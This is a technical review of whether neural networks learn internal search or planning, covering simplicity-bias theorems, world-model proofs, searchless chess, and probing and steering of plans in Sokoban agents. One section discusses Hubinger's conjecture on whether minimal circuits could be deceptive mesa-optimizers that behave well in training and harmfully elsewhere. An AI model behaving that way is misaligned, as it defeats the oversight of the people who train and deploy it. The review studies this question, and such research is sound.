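The sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. If every nonzero weight is as small as possible, the left side is the number of nonzero weights. A function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need about 50,000 of them.

This goes against Vendrov on the crux, but in a setting without the fixed budget. A looped network can run for any number of steps, so a slow search doesn't need larger weights. For residual networks, a common design that normally runs each layer once, Musat cites Jacot (2025), which relates the smallest possible weights to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the function. A circuit has no loops, so each step of a search needs its own gates, and a preference for small weights would then favour computation that needs fewer gates. Whether weight decay helps search seems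 to depend on whether the network can reuse the same weights many times.

Musat's theorem also describes only the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. Musat's preliminary work suggests that drawing weights at random from the usual distributions would not favour short programs in the same way.

There is more direct evidence of a simplicity bias, but it doesn't clearly favour search. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses work by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on which Boolean functions a network computes when its parameters are random. The probability of a function $f$ roughly follows $2^{-\tilde{K}(f)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Mingard and colleagues substituted $\tilde{K}$, a measure based on a compression method that finds repeated patterns. Such a measure can overestimate the complexity of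 a short program with irregular outputs. In the game where a hash scrambles the string after every move, a very short search program finds the winning moves, but a list of those moves would hardly compress. A bias toward compressible behaviour might therefore favour a few rough rules over a search like that.

Vendrov also gave a counterexample to the general claim that training finds simple behaviours because they take up more of the parameter space. If the model is a single square matrix, a behaviour that discards information takes up more space than any single behaviour that preserves it. But a randomly chosen matrix almost never discards information, so the pressure toward the simpler behaviours is negligible. The claim therefore needs further assumptions about the network.

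### The minimal-circuit conjecture

Hubinger and colleagues saw the same tension in 2019. They expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to work against them, since a time penalty favours computing useful heuristics in advance, during training. For the extreme case, they conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops. The smallest circuit has the fewest gates, and the shallowest has the fewest gates on its longest path.

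The intuition is that if a search inside the circuit reaches a conclusion that could have been built in, a smaller circuit would contain only the conclusion. This can't be literally true of every search, because building in the conclusion for every input would take a table of answers, which can be far larger than the search. A table for 100-bit inputs may need $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$, whereas a circuit can run a million-step program with something like $10^{12}$ gates, enough for a reasonably quick search. The conjecture therefore holds only if there is a direct method, like the sorting network, that is smaller than both the search and the table.

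Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the fastest way to solve some problems may be to search. The post takes up a question from the researcher Paul Christiano, who had suggested that the fastest way to solve a problem would not involve deception, meaning that a model behaves well in training and harmfully elsewhere. Suppose a circuit has to classify images according to whatever training examples come with them. Since the examples change each time, the fastest approach may be to learn a classifier from them and then run it. This learning is a search over possible classifiers, so the minimal circuit would contain a search. A fast learning procedure need not produce a fast classifier, so any safety that comes from minimizing the circuit would not carry over to the classifier it finds.

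One commenter asked why the circuit wouldn't just hardcode the right policy. Hubinger answered that stored answers take up more space with each added task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. Hubinger also doubted that anything would be much better than gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would fail on unlimited inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics, arguing that you use learning when you don't know enough to write the heuristics down.

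Another commenter noticed that the formal proof uses no facts about deception or search. It shows that if the minimal circuit for a collection of tasks has some property on one of them, the tasks can be merged into a single task whose minimal circuit also has that property. The argument therefore depends entirely on the premise that learning is sometimes the fastest method. That premise seems plausible when the crucial information arrives only at run time, which makes the conjecture doubtful as a claim about all problems. The argument is much less relevant to chess, where the rules never change and training can prepare for them.

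Vendrov thinks the two posts mostly address different questions. Hubinger asks whether a minimal circuit could ever be deceptive, and Vendrov asks what training does by default. Gradient descent is not a search for minimal circuits.

### Half a search

Training improves a network in small steps, so it may not find a search algorithm even if search would be the best use of the network's computation. Hubinger and colleagues call an algorithm reachable if training can get to it by a path along which performance improves more or less steadily. They worried that a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before it improved performance at all.

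Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found something similar in *The Depth Ceiling*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on maps in which several equally long branches lead away from a starting point. The network is given the end of one branch as its target and must name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike from the start, so the network can beat guessing only by tracing the whole path between the start and the target.

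A small transformer trained on this task first learned to name any neighbour of the starting point, which amounts to guessing among the branches. It then either jumped to perfect accuracy on new maps or memorized the training maps and never learned to plan. When all the training problems had the same length, it failed beyond three steps of look-ahead, whereas earlier work that mixed in shorter problems had reached at least 15. Large language models trained on moderately long problems could solve somewhat longer ones, but models trained only on the longer ones never beat guessing. So the networks could run the algorithm but had difficulty learning it.

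The small transformers that succeeded seem mostly to have worked backward from the target, which is planning but doesn't require comparing several plans. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also describes a circuit that works backward, and argues that a network can learn it when trained to predict several tokens (pieces of text) at once, but not when trained on the next token alone. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can produce a form of depth-first search, given suitably chosen examples of written-out reasoning. Those examples include the steps of the search, which makes it much easier to learn than from final answers alone.

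Some partial forms of search could improve performance from the start. Suppose a network's heuristics choose a bad move 10% of the time. The network then learns to predict the immediate result of its preferred move, which exposes 30% of the bad ones, and it switches to its second choice in those cases. If the second choice is also bad 10% of the time, the error rate falls to 7.3%. Checking a second reply, or looking one move further, could reduce it again. Learning to list alternatives without a way to evaluate them would not help. A plausible path to search therefore begins with checking the move that heuristics already suggest, and adds more candidates and depth later.

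Xu and colleagues chose their maps to rule out shortcuts, but the maps also give no partial reward for learning to search, because looking one step ahead reveals nothing about which branch is right. In chess, looking one move ahead prevents some blunders, so search is probably easier to learn. But chess also rewards heuristics at every stage, and as they improve, they leave fewer mistakes for a crude search to catch.

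### Search with unreliable predictions

Another objection is that search generalizes well only if the network's knowledge of options, consequences and values remains accurate in new situations. If the network predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it predicts all the steps of a ten-step plan correctly only about 60% of the time.

Comparing many plans can make matters worse, because a search tends to choose plans whose value it overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the network's value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The plan that looks best will be overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. A heuristic that always suggests the same sensible action avoids this problem. In *Lab Rotation Report*, planning with a learned model hurt performance in mazes that were very different from the training mazes.

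Vendrov suspects that, at a given level of capability, systems that search are more likely to fail catastrophically in unfamiliar situations than systems that rely on heuristics. Vendrov also suggests that a large, opaque network might be safer than a program written in readable code, because human programmers favour programs that search explicitly to optimise simple objectives. Vendrov acknowledges that this is speculative. Heuristics can also fail badly in new situations, and where the rules are exact and stable, as in board games, a network may predict consequences well in positions it has never seen.

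### AlphaStar and the steam engine

A commenter on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* challenged Vendrov to describe an algorithm that approached human abilities without search. Vendrov admitted to having described hierarchical control only vaguely, and offered the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Vendrov considered AlphaStar superhuman and thought it very unlikely that the program evaluated many possibilities before acting.

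AlphaStar shows that a program can play a strategic game well without a handwritten search. It is weaker evidence about what the network does internally, because Vendrov inferred that from its design and play. AlphaStar has a recurrent memory, so it could in principle continue a computation from one action to the next.

The commenter replied that a bundle of heuristics could not build a printing press or a steam engine unless it had acquired those heuristics through long trial and error. People, the commenter argued, built both without generations of breeding better steam-engine engineers. Vendrov put more weight on culture, which lets people accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a large scale, than on any one person's ability to search. The commenter agreed that culture matters but thought search obviously did too.

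Stored responses alone can't easily explain inventions, since the inventor has never seen the finished device. But people improved steam engines over many years by building them, watching them fail and changing the design. Much of that search took place in workshops, and people passed on the results in drawings and books. The example is good evidence that invention requires search somewhere, but only weak evidence that the search has to happen within a single run of a network.

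By the end of the exchange, the two suspected that they mostly disagreed about the word "search". The commenter accepted that networks won't run through solutions one by one, but didn't think this mattered much for alignment. Vendrov used the word somewhat more broadly, to include systems that behave as if they were comparing solutions, especially in situations unlike their training. Under either definition, there is still a factual question about whether a network's problem-solving ability carries over to problems and goals it did not train on.

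### Many heuristics and a small search

Another commenter, tailcalled, asked why it had to be all search or none, suggesting that a network learns a great many heuristics about what usually works and also a much more efficient search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that networks might already be doing something like this, but wouldn't call a network very search-like if search were only a tiny part of how it solved the task.

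Suppose a network's heuristics narrow 1,024 possible plans to four, and it then compares those four to choose one. By the earlier measure, the heuristics supply eight bits of selection and the search supplies two. This network relies mainly on heuristics by Vendrov's standard, yet the choice among the last four plans might decide whether it wins.

This middle view fits the evidence on reachability best, since a small search can grow out of good heuristics and does not have to appear all at once. It also avoids most of the cost that Vendrov objects to. The three views lead to different expectations about what researchers should find inside a trained network:

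| What researchers examine | Mainly search | Mainly heuristics | Heuristics with a small search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations before a choice | Many candidate plans and an evaluation of each | Features of the present situation that lead straight to an action | A few promising candidates, some followed further than others |
| Extra computation at run time | Clearly better choices on hard problems | Little improvement | Some improvement, which soon levels off |
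| Disabling any look-ahead | Performance collapses | Almost no effect | Errors increase mainly where the usual rules mislead |
| New situations under familiar rules | Performance holds up | Performance falls as familiar patterns disappear | Performance falls, but less |
| Substituting a different goal | The same machinery plans for the new goal | No single goal to replace | Works for goals that the existing heuristics also serve |
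| Progress during training | A sudden jump once the parts work together | Gradual gains as rules accumulate | Heuristics first, then gains from looking ahead |

No single row is decisive. A controller can accept a new goal without searching, as a thermostat does when someone turns the dial, and a search with a poor world model would also do badly in new situations. The middle view is the hardest to refute, because almost any trace of look-ahead is compatible with it. To test it, researchers have to check whether a network looks ahead and measure how much its performance depends on doing so.

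## What planning-like behaviour can and cannot prove

An agent that reliably reaches distant goals must know a good deal about what its actions lead to, and one version of this claim has now been proved. Reaching those goals doesn't prove that the agent searches through possible futures before it acts, because several other processes can produce the same behaviour.

### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

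*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training, so it also covers model-free agents.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as an input, such as reaching a particular state at the next step or at some later time. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot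 can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, if $\delta = 0.1$ and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of these transition probabilities. They proved that when $n$ is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine such an estimate. For an outcome whose true probability is $p$, the error is at most

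$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action works half the time and $\delta = 0.1$. If the agent can handle 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.075, and with 10,001 sub-goals it is at most 0.0075. Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough, though with $\delta = 0.9$ the same accuracy takes about nine times as many sub-goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound for 101 sub-goals at $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may not know that the outcome is possible.

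The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. To find out how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, the procedure gives the agent a goal that requires trying the action, say, 20 times. The agent can aim for at most $k$ successes or for more than $k$, and its first move commits it to one of the two. The procedure then raises $k$ until the agent changes its choice.

If the true probability is 30%, the chance of more than 5 successes in 20 attempts is 58%, and the chance of more than 6 is 39%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is 5 and on "at most $k$" when $k$ is 6. The switch implies that about 6 successes in 20 is typical, so the estimate is close to 30%. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could switch at 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate is less exact. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

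We can recover the probabilities of outcomes from an agent's choices only if the agent pursues goals that take more than one step. An agent that only has to bring about the right outcome at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at one-step goals.

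They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.17 for the least experienced agents, with goals of depth 10, to about 0.03 for the most experienced, with goals of depth 200. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so good average performance seems to be enough in practice. But these agents were model-based, meaning that each had learned an explicit model and used it to compute its choices. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the extraction works, but not that model-free training would produce a model to extract.

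The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomize, $\delta$ has to be below one half, because an agent that picks a side of each bet with equal probability achieves at least half the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. The paper also shows that simpler bets, such as a choice between several successes in a row and several failures in a row, are enough for agents that don't randomize. The error then shrinks faster, roughly as $\log n / n$.

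A practical objection is that no real agent is good at every goal in a large world. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that such competence is generically unattainable and proves a local version of the theorem instead. In this version, competence at a certain set of goals guarantees that an agent knows some of the environment's transitions, but not necessarily all of them. A capable agent might therefore predict some parts of its world accurately and others hardly at all.

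### Why a world model is not yet a search

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A policy is just a mapping from situations and goals to actions. An enormous table listing the right first move for every bet would satisfy the theorem, and the procedure would recover accurate probabilities from it, even though the table would never predict anything or compare two plans.

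Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, would not count such a table as a world model. They point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves, and think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. On their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function can read the state of the world from its activations. Unlike Richens and colleagues, they don't require the model to predict the effects of actions. Two papers that both report a "world model" may therefore have found quite different things. In practice, no network could store a table for a large environment, so it has to compress its knowledge. Representing the transition probabilities is a natural way to do so, but the theorem does not guarantee that the network will.

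The extension to partial observability shows how little planning the theorem requires. Cifuentes notes that after the first move, an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random, because with no time limit it will eventually reach the right state and try the action there. It only has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed. It may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has, because the goals refer to the true state of the world, not to what the agent observes. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

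The theorem gives some support to the case for internal search. A planner needs to predict the effects of its actions, and the theorem shows that a general enough agent has the information to do this. Planning with that information is an obvious way to handle new goals. But the theorem covers only agents that accept many different goals, and most game-playing networks have just one.

### Grandmaster-level chess without tree search

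Chess is the best-known case where people have taken skilled play as evidence of search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without an external search algorithm. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single Stockfish process about 8,864 days.

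They then trained transformers to reproduce Stockfish's estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. Given a position and a possible move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate in a single forward pass. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The results below come from the same puzzles and from a tournament between programs. The tournament ratings are not comparable with the rating against humans.

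| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

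Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Adding search raised its rating by 440 points over its value network alone, and AlphaZero's by 478. The transformer finished 412 points below the Stockfish setting that had produced its training data, which means it would score about 9% against that setting by the usual Elo formula. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether more scale would close the gap, and they warn that the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive. Their 2024 figures are for a fairly plain network, and they cite a Leela transformer from the same year that was about the same size and played better with less computation.

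Although the system is called "searchless", the short program around the network compares candidate moves, looking only one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to name Stockfish's preferred move directly, without comparing moves. With equal amounts of training data, these networks were about 250 points weaker. The researchers suspect this is mainly because a best move carries less information than a full set of estimates.

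The player also had some help from Stockfish in positions that were already won. When the network gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program checked this with Stockfish and played the one Stockfish chose. Without this help, the network could switch between winning plans and end up with a draw. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to checkmate in five, because both moves fell in the top category of predicted values. The network has no memory of its previous moves, so it can't carry a plan from one turn to the next.

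That doesn't rule out look-ahead within a single move. Ruoss and colleagues observe that a transformer could use its layers to carry out a step-by-step computation such as search, with more layers allowing more steps. They compared networks with the same number of parameters but different depths. The 2-layer network solved 54.7% of puzzles, the 8-layer network 79.5%, the 16-layer network 81.3% and the 32-layer network 79.5%. This is what we would expect if the network did a few steps of look-ahead, but extra layers also allow more elaborate heuristics. Examining the activations is more informative, and other researchers who did so found look-ahead in a Leela network.

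The chess result shows that strong play is poor evidence for internal search, because Stockfish could have done most of the searching before training, with the network learning to approximate the results. The result is a less direct test of the 2019 prediction by Hubinger and colleagues that a model-free agent would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. That prediction concerned an agent that learns from reward, without an engine to supply billions of answers.

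### Other explanations, and how to test them

Suppose an agent in a maze walks away from food it can see, goes around a long wall and reaches the food by the shortest route. It may have planned the detour, but there are at least five other explanations.

| Explanation | How the agent gets around the wall | What would separate it from planning |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized policy | It turns the layout directly into a good first step, because training covered many similar mazes | Extra time to compute does not improve its choices, even in hard mazes |
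| Bundle of heuristics | It follows rules such as "if a wall blocks the food, go toward the nearer end" | It goes wrong where the usual rules mislead, and changing a future route in its activations has no effect |
| Recall of a familiar plan | It has learned the route through this maze | It fails when someone rearranges the walls |
| Step-by-step feedback control | It follows a signal, such as a smell that spreads around the wall | It enters visible dead ends if the signal points that way, and probes find no moves beyond the next one |
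| Future information that it does not use | It uses any of the methods above, while its activations also happen to indicate where it will go | Changing that information does not change its route |

Behaviour alone can establish that a system searched only if the task cannot be solved without search. The game in which a hash function scrambles a string after every move meets this condition, but mazes, chess and most real tasks do not.

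Extra thinking time is easiest to give to recurrent networks, because researchers can run them for several more internal steps before they act. If an agent then makes better choices on hard problems, as some Sokoban-playing agents do, it might be using the extra steps to plan. It might also be using them to estimate its current situation better, especially if its view is limited or noisy. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out planning either, because a network might complete its search within its normal steps and have no way to use more.

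Unfamiliar layouts are a good test for memorized plans. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. Since the pieces still move the same way, the drop suggests that the network relied heavily on familiar patterns. It doesn't prove that the network had no look-ahead, because a search would also do worse if its value estimates were wrong in unusual positions.

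Probes can show whether a network's activations contain future moves, but only when compared against a suitable baseline. Li and colleagues call a representation "learned" only if an equally simple probe could not read the same information from the input. They call it "emergent" only if the information is also absent from the output, because a network will represent anything it has to output. They also suggest testing a probe on a random transformation of the input to see how much it can find when the network has learned nothing.

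A probe may also guess part of a plan instead of reading it from the agent's activations. If an agent has moved east three times, the probe can guess that it will go east again. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that such simple continuation rules can make a plan seem more complete than it is. Its probe reads the whole plan from a fixed set of activations, which leaves less room for guessing. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) avoids probes and measures how much compressed summaries of a model's internal states reveal about its later text. But this measure is still correlational, and the model may not use the information.

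Causal interventions test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations have two parts. One part contains a perfect model of the world, but the rest of the network reads only the other part. A probe would find the world model easily, but changing that model would not affect the network's output.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) proposes two causal conditions for planning in language models. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later, and must also cause it to write a context that leads up to the word. For example, a model that plans to end a line with a particular rhyme should also choose earlier words that fit the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also uses causal criteria to separate planning from improvisation,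 and gives examples that these criteria can't classify with certainty.

An agent could pass all of these tests and still follow a single plan that it never compared with another. For agents that push boxes, a checklist in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) also covers whether the agent refines its plan over successive internal steps, drops a route that is blocked or worse than another, and extends several partial plans in parallel. Evidence of the last two behaviours comes closest to showing search in the narrow sense.

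### Foraging agents with a memory

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reported planning-like behaviour in model-free agents and took it as evidence that planning can emerge without an explicit world model. The agents live in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid, but see only a 9-by-11 window of it. They must find cows to eat and water to drink, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Food runs out locally, so an agent has to leave a patch and come back later. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. The main network was recurrent, with 512 memory units, and trained for 3 billion steps.

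In a new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analyzed 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit. The agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. Agents without a recurrent memory often got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

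These results are good evidence that the agents remember places and choose between them sensibly. Every arena was new, so the agents could not have been following routes learned in training. But they could behave this way without planning. An agent could remember where it had found food, score each place based on past experience and head for the best one, correcting its direction as it went, without predicting what would happen along the way.

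The main evidence for planning is that linear decoders using only the memory units could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline built from the average distance agents travel. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained each decoder on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest.

That baseline is weak. An agent's current position is a strong clue to its later position, because it can move only so far and the arena has edges. A decoder given the agent's position and direction of travel might do well without any information about its plans. The study's decoder could also recover positions 50 to 100 steps in the past, as we would expect if it relied mostly on the current position. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found, however, that decoding the past and the future relied on increasingly different units at longer intervals. Direction of travel might explain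 this too, since the agent is moving toward its future positions and away from its past ones.

Training also helped the networks represent their position, because they had to report how far they were from their starting point as well as earn reward. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the reporting task, the accuracy of decoding past and future positions fell to chance. The representation of current position was not emergent by Li and colleagues' standard, because the networks had to output that position.

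Removing the task also roughly tested whether the agents needed the decodable information. Their movement patterns barely changed without the task, although they earned less reward in large arenas. This suggests that most of the planning-like behaviour did not depend on the decodable future positions. The network may have stored the same information in a form that a linear decoder cannot read, but then the decoding results are not evidence of planning in those agents.

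The study's listed methods don't include changing the activations or giving the agent extra time to compute before a move. A stronger test would first compare the decoder with one given only the agent's position, direction of travel and the locations of the patches it has visited. If the memory units predicted the agent's path better, researchers could change the decoded destination and see whether the agent went there. They could also block a familiar route within the agent's view and check whether the decoded path changed before the agent reached the obstacle.

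## Sokoban agents that form and revise plans internally

Agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, are the best-documented case of networks that learned to plan without a built-in planner or model of the game. Researchers have decoded an agent's plan, changed it inside the network, and added walls during a game to see whether the plan would change.

### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

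In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares, one box at a time, and can never pull them. A box in a corner is stuck permanently, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a long straight wall can slide along it but can't leave it. A push can also make the level unsolvable without trapping the box, for example by blocking a corridor that the player still needs to enter. A good player therefore has to foresee these problems before the first push. In its general form, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

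Most of the research uses Boxoban, a large set of computer-generated levels with four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also incurs a small penalty for each step and has about 120 steps to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, filtered Sokoban levels to make harder sets. The medium set contains levels that a small trained network failed ten times in a row, and the hard set contains levels that a stronger network failed to solve. The small network had a single recurrent layer and no memory from one move to the next, yet it solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. With so little computation per move, it can't have planned very far. Most ordinary Sokoban levels therefore seem to require only good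 heuristics, and planning seems to matter mainly in the remaining few percent.

### The DRC agent

Guez and colleagues used a design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to test whether a network could learn to plan from reward alone. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory is arranged as a grid. In the Sokoban agent, each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is the map formed by one of these numbers across all squares. To update a square, the layer combines the numbers in the 3-by-3 block around it, using the same weights for every square.

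The main version, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers and runs all three in order, three times before each move, so the agent gets nine layers of computation per move. Each run through the three layers is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move, so a computation can continue while the agent walks. Information mostly travels one square per layer, although the network also sends board-wide averages and maxima to every square. After the last tick, an ordinary network turns the maps into a choice of move and an estimate of future reward.

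After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. A ResNet, a deep network without recurrence, solved 96%. An agent that could simulate future moves with a model of the environment solved 84%, and two networks whose structure imitated planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. The DRC agent's success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, which was more than it had trained on.

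Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. To test the use of extra time, they made trained agents start a level with up to ten actions that had no effect. DRC agents then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a recurrent network without map-shaped memory did not improve. Waiting could not have given the agents a better view, because the whole board is visible and nothing moves during the wait, but the result doesn't show what they used the time for.

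### Agents that pace before they push

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and found a similar benefit. Six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, though the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels that the agent solved only with extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing a first push that looks good but makes the level unsolvable.

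The agent had also found a way to get extra time without help. It sometimes walked in a loop and came back to where it started without touching a box. Each step reduced its score by 0.1 points, so a six-step loop reduced it by 0.6. Since finishing a level earned 10 points, the loop would raise the agent's expected score if it increased the chance of finishing by more than about six percentage points. Looping should therefore be worthwhile when the agent's plan is poor and a mistake is likely.

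Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared plans decoded from the network at the start of a loop with plans from the same point in other games. Plans at the start of a loop scored 51 out of 100 for how well they matched the agent's later moves, while the others scored 68. Plans also improved faster during loops, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60.

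Two further experiments make it unlikely that most loops were accidents. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The agent stood still more often as that penalty shrank, but the total time it spent standing or looping stayed about the same. Model-free training had taught the agent to accept a penalty in exchange for more computation time when it needed it.

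### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues examined what a DRC(3,3) agent computes during that time. Their agent solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Because the rules of Sokoban are local, they guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and they trained linear probes to read two concepts from the network's memory of each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
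- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

The correct labels depend on what the agent does in the rest of the game, but each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. Bush and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 only if a probe finds every square with a given label and never applies the label wrongly. For box pushes, probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. Baseline probes that received the raw contents of the square and its eight neighbours scored only about 0.4. For the agent's own steps, probes on the network scored about 0.82 and the baseline probes about 0.34.

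Seeing a larger area of the board helped the baseline probes much more than the probes on the network. This suggests that the network gathers information from distant parts of the board and stores the result at the relevant square. The decoded labels form a map of arrows that usually connects boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of upcoming moves. Probes for the agent's move one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they had access to a layer's memory of the whole board, so the team rejected that hypothesis. A probing study could easily have missed the plan if it had looked only for a list of moves.

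When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, it performed 15 extra ticks, and the decoded map of arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks. The agent also solved more levels after waiting, so its plans probably improved. The closer match alone would not show this, because the network could have been settling on a decision, whether good or bad.

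Handmade levels tested more directly whether the agent used the time to look further ahead. In each level, the agent starts next to a box that it can immediately push onto a target. But that target is at the entrance to a corridor with another box and target at the far end, so the push blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backward from the far end during these steps. Once it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the first box out of the way.

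We would expect this pattern if the agent has to trace a path to find out that its first plan is bad. A rule such as "don't push boxes into corridors" explains it less well, because applying the rule would not take more time for a longer corridor.

Bush and colleagues also watched the agent revise its plans in other handmade levels. In some, it first planned to push a box along a short route that would have required standing somewhere it couldn't reach, then switched to a longer one. In others, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a game, the agent changed its plan to go around it. It adapted less reliably when they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, sometimes keeping its old plan, perhaps because the network treats a connected route as finished.

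### Changing the plan

If the agent acts on the map of arrows, changing the map should change where it goes. Bush and colleagues took the weights $w_k$ that a probe had learned for a label *k* and added them to the network's activations at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is what one layer stores for the square in column *x* and row *y*. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added a vector representing "never" to $g_{x,y}$ for the squares on the short route, and a vector representing a direction for the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison,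 they repeated the experiment with random vectors of about the same size.

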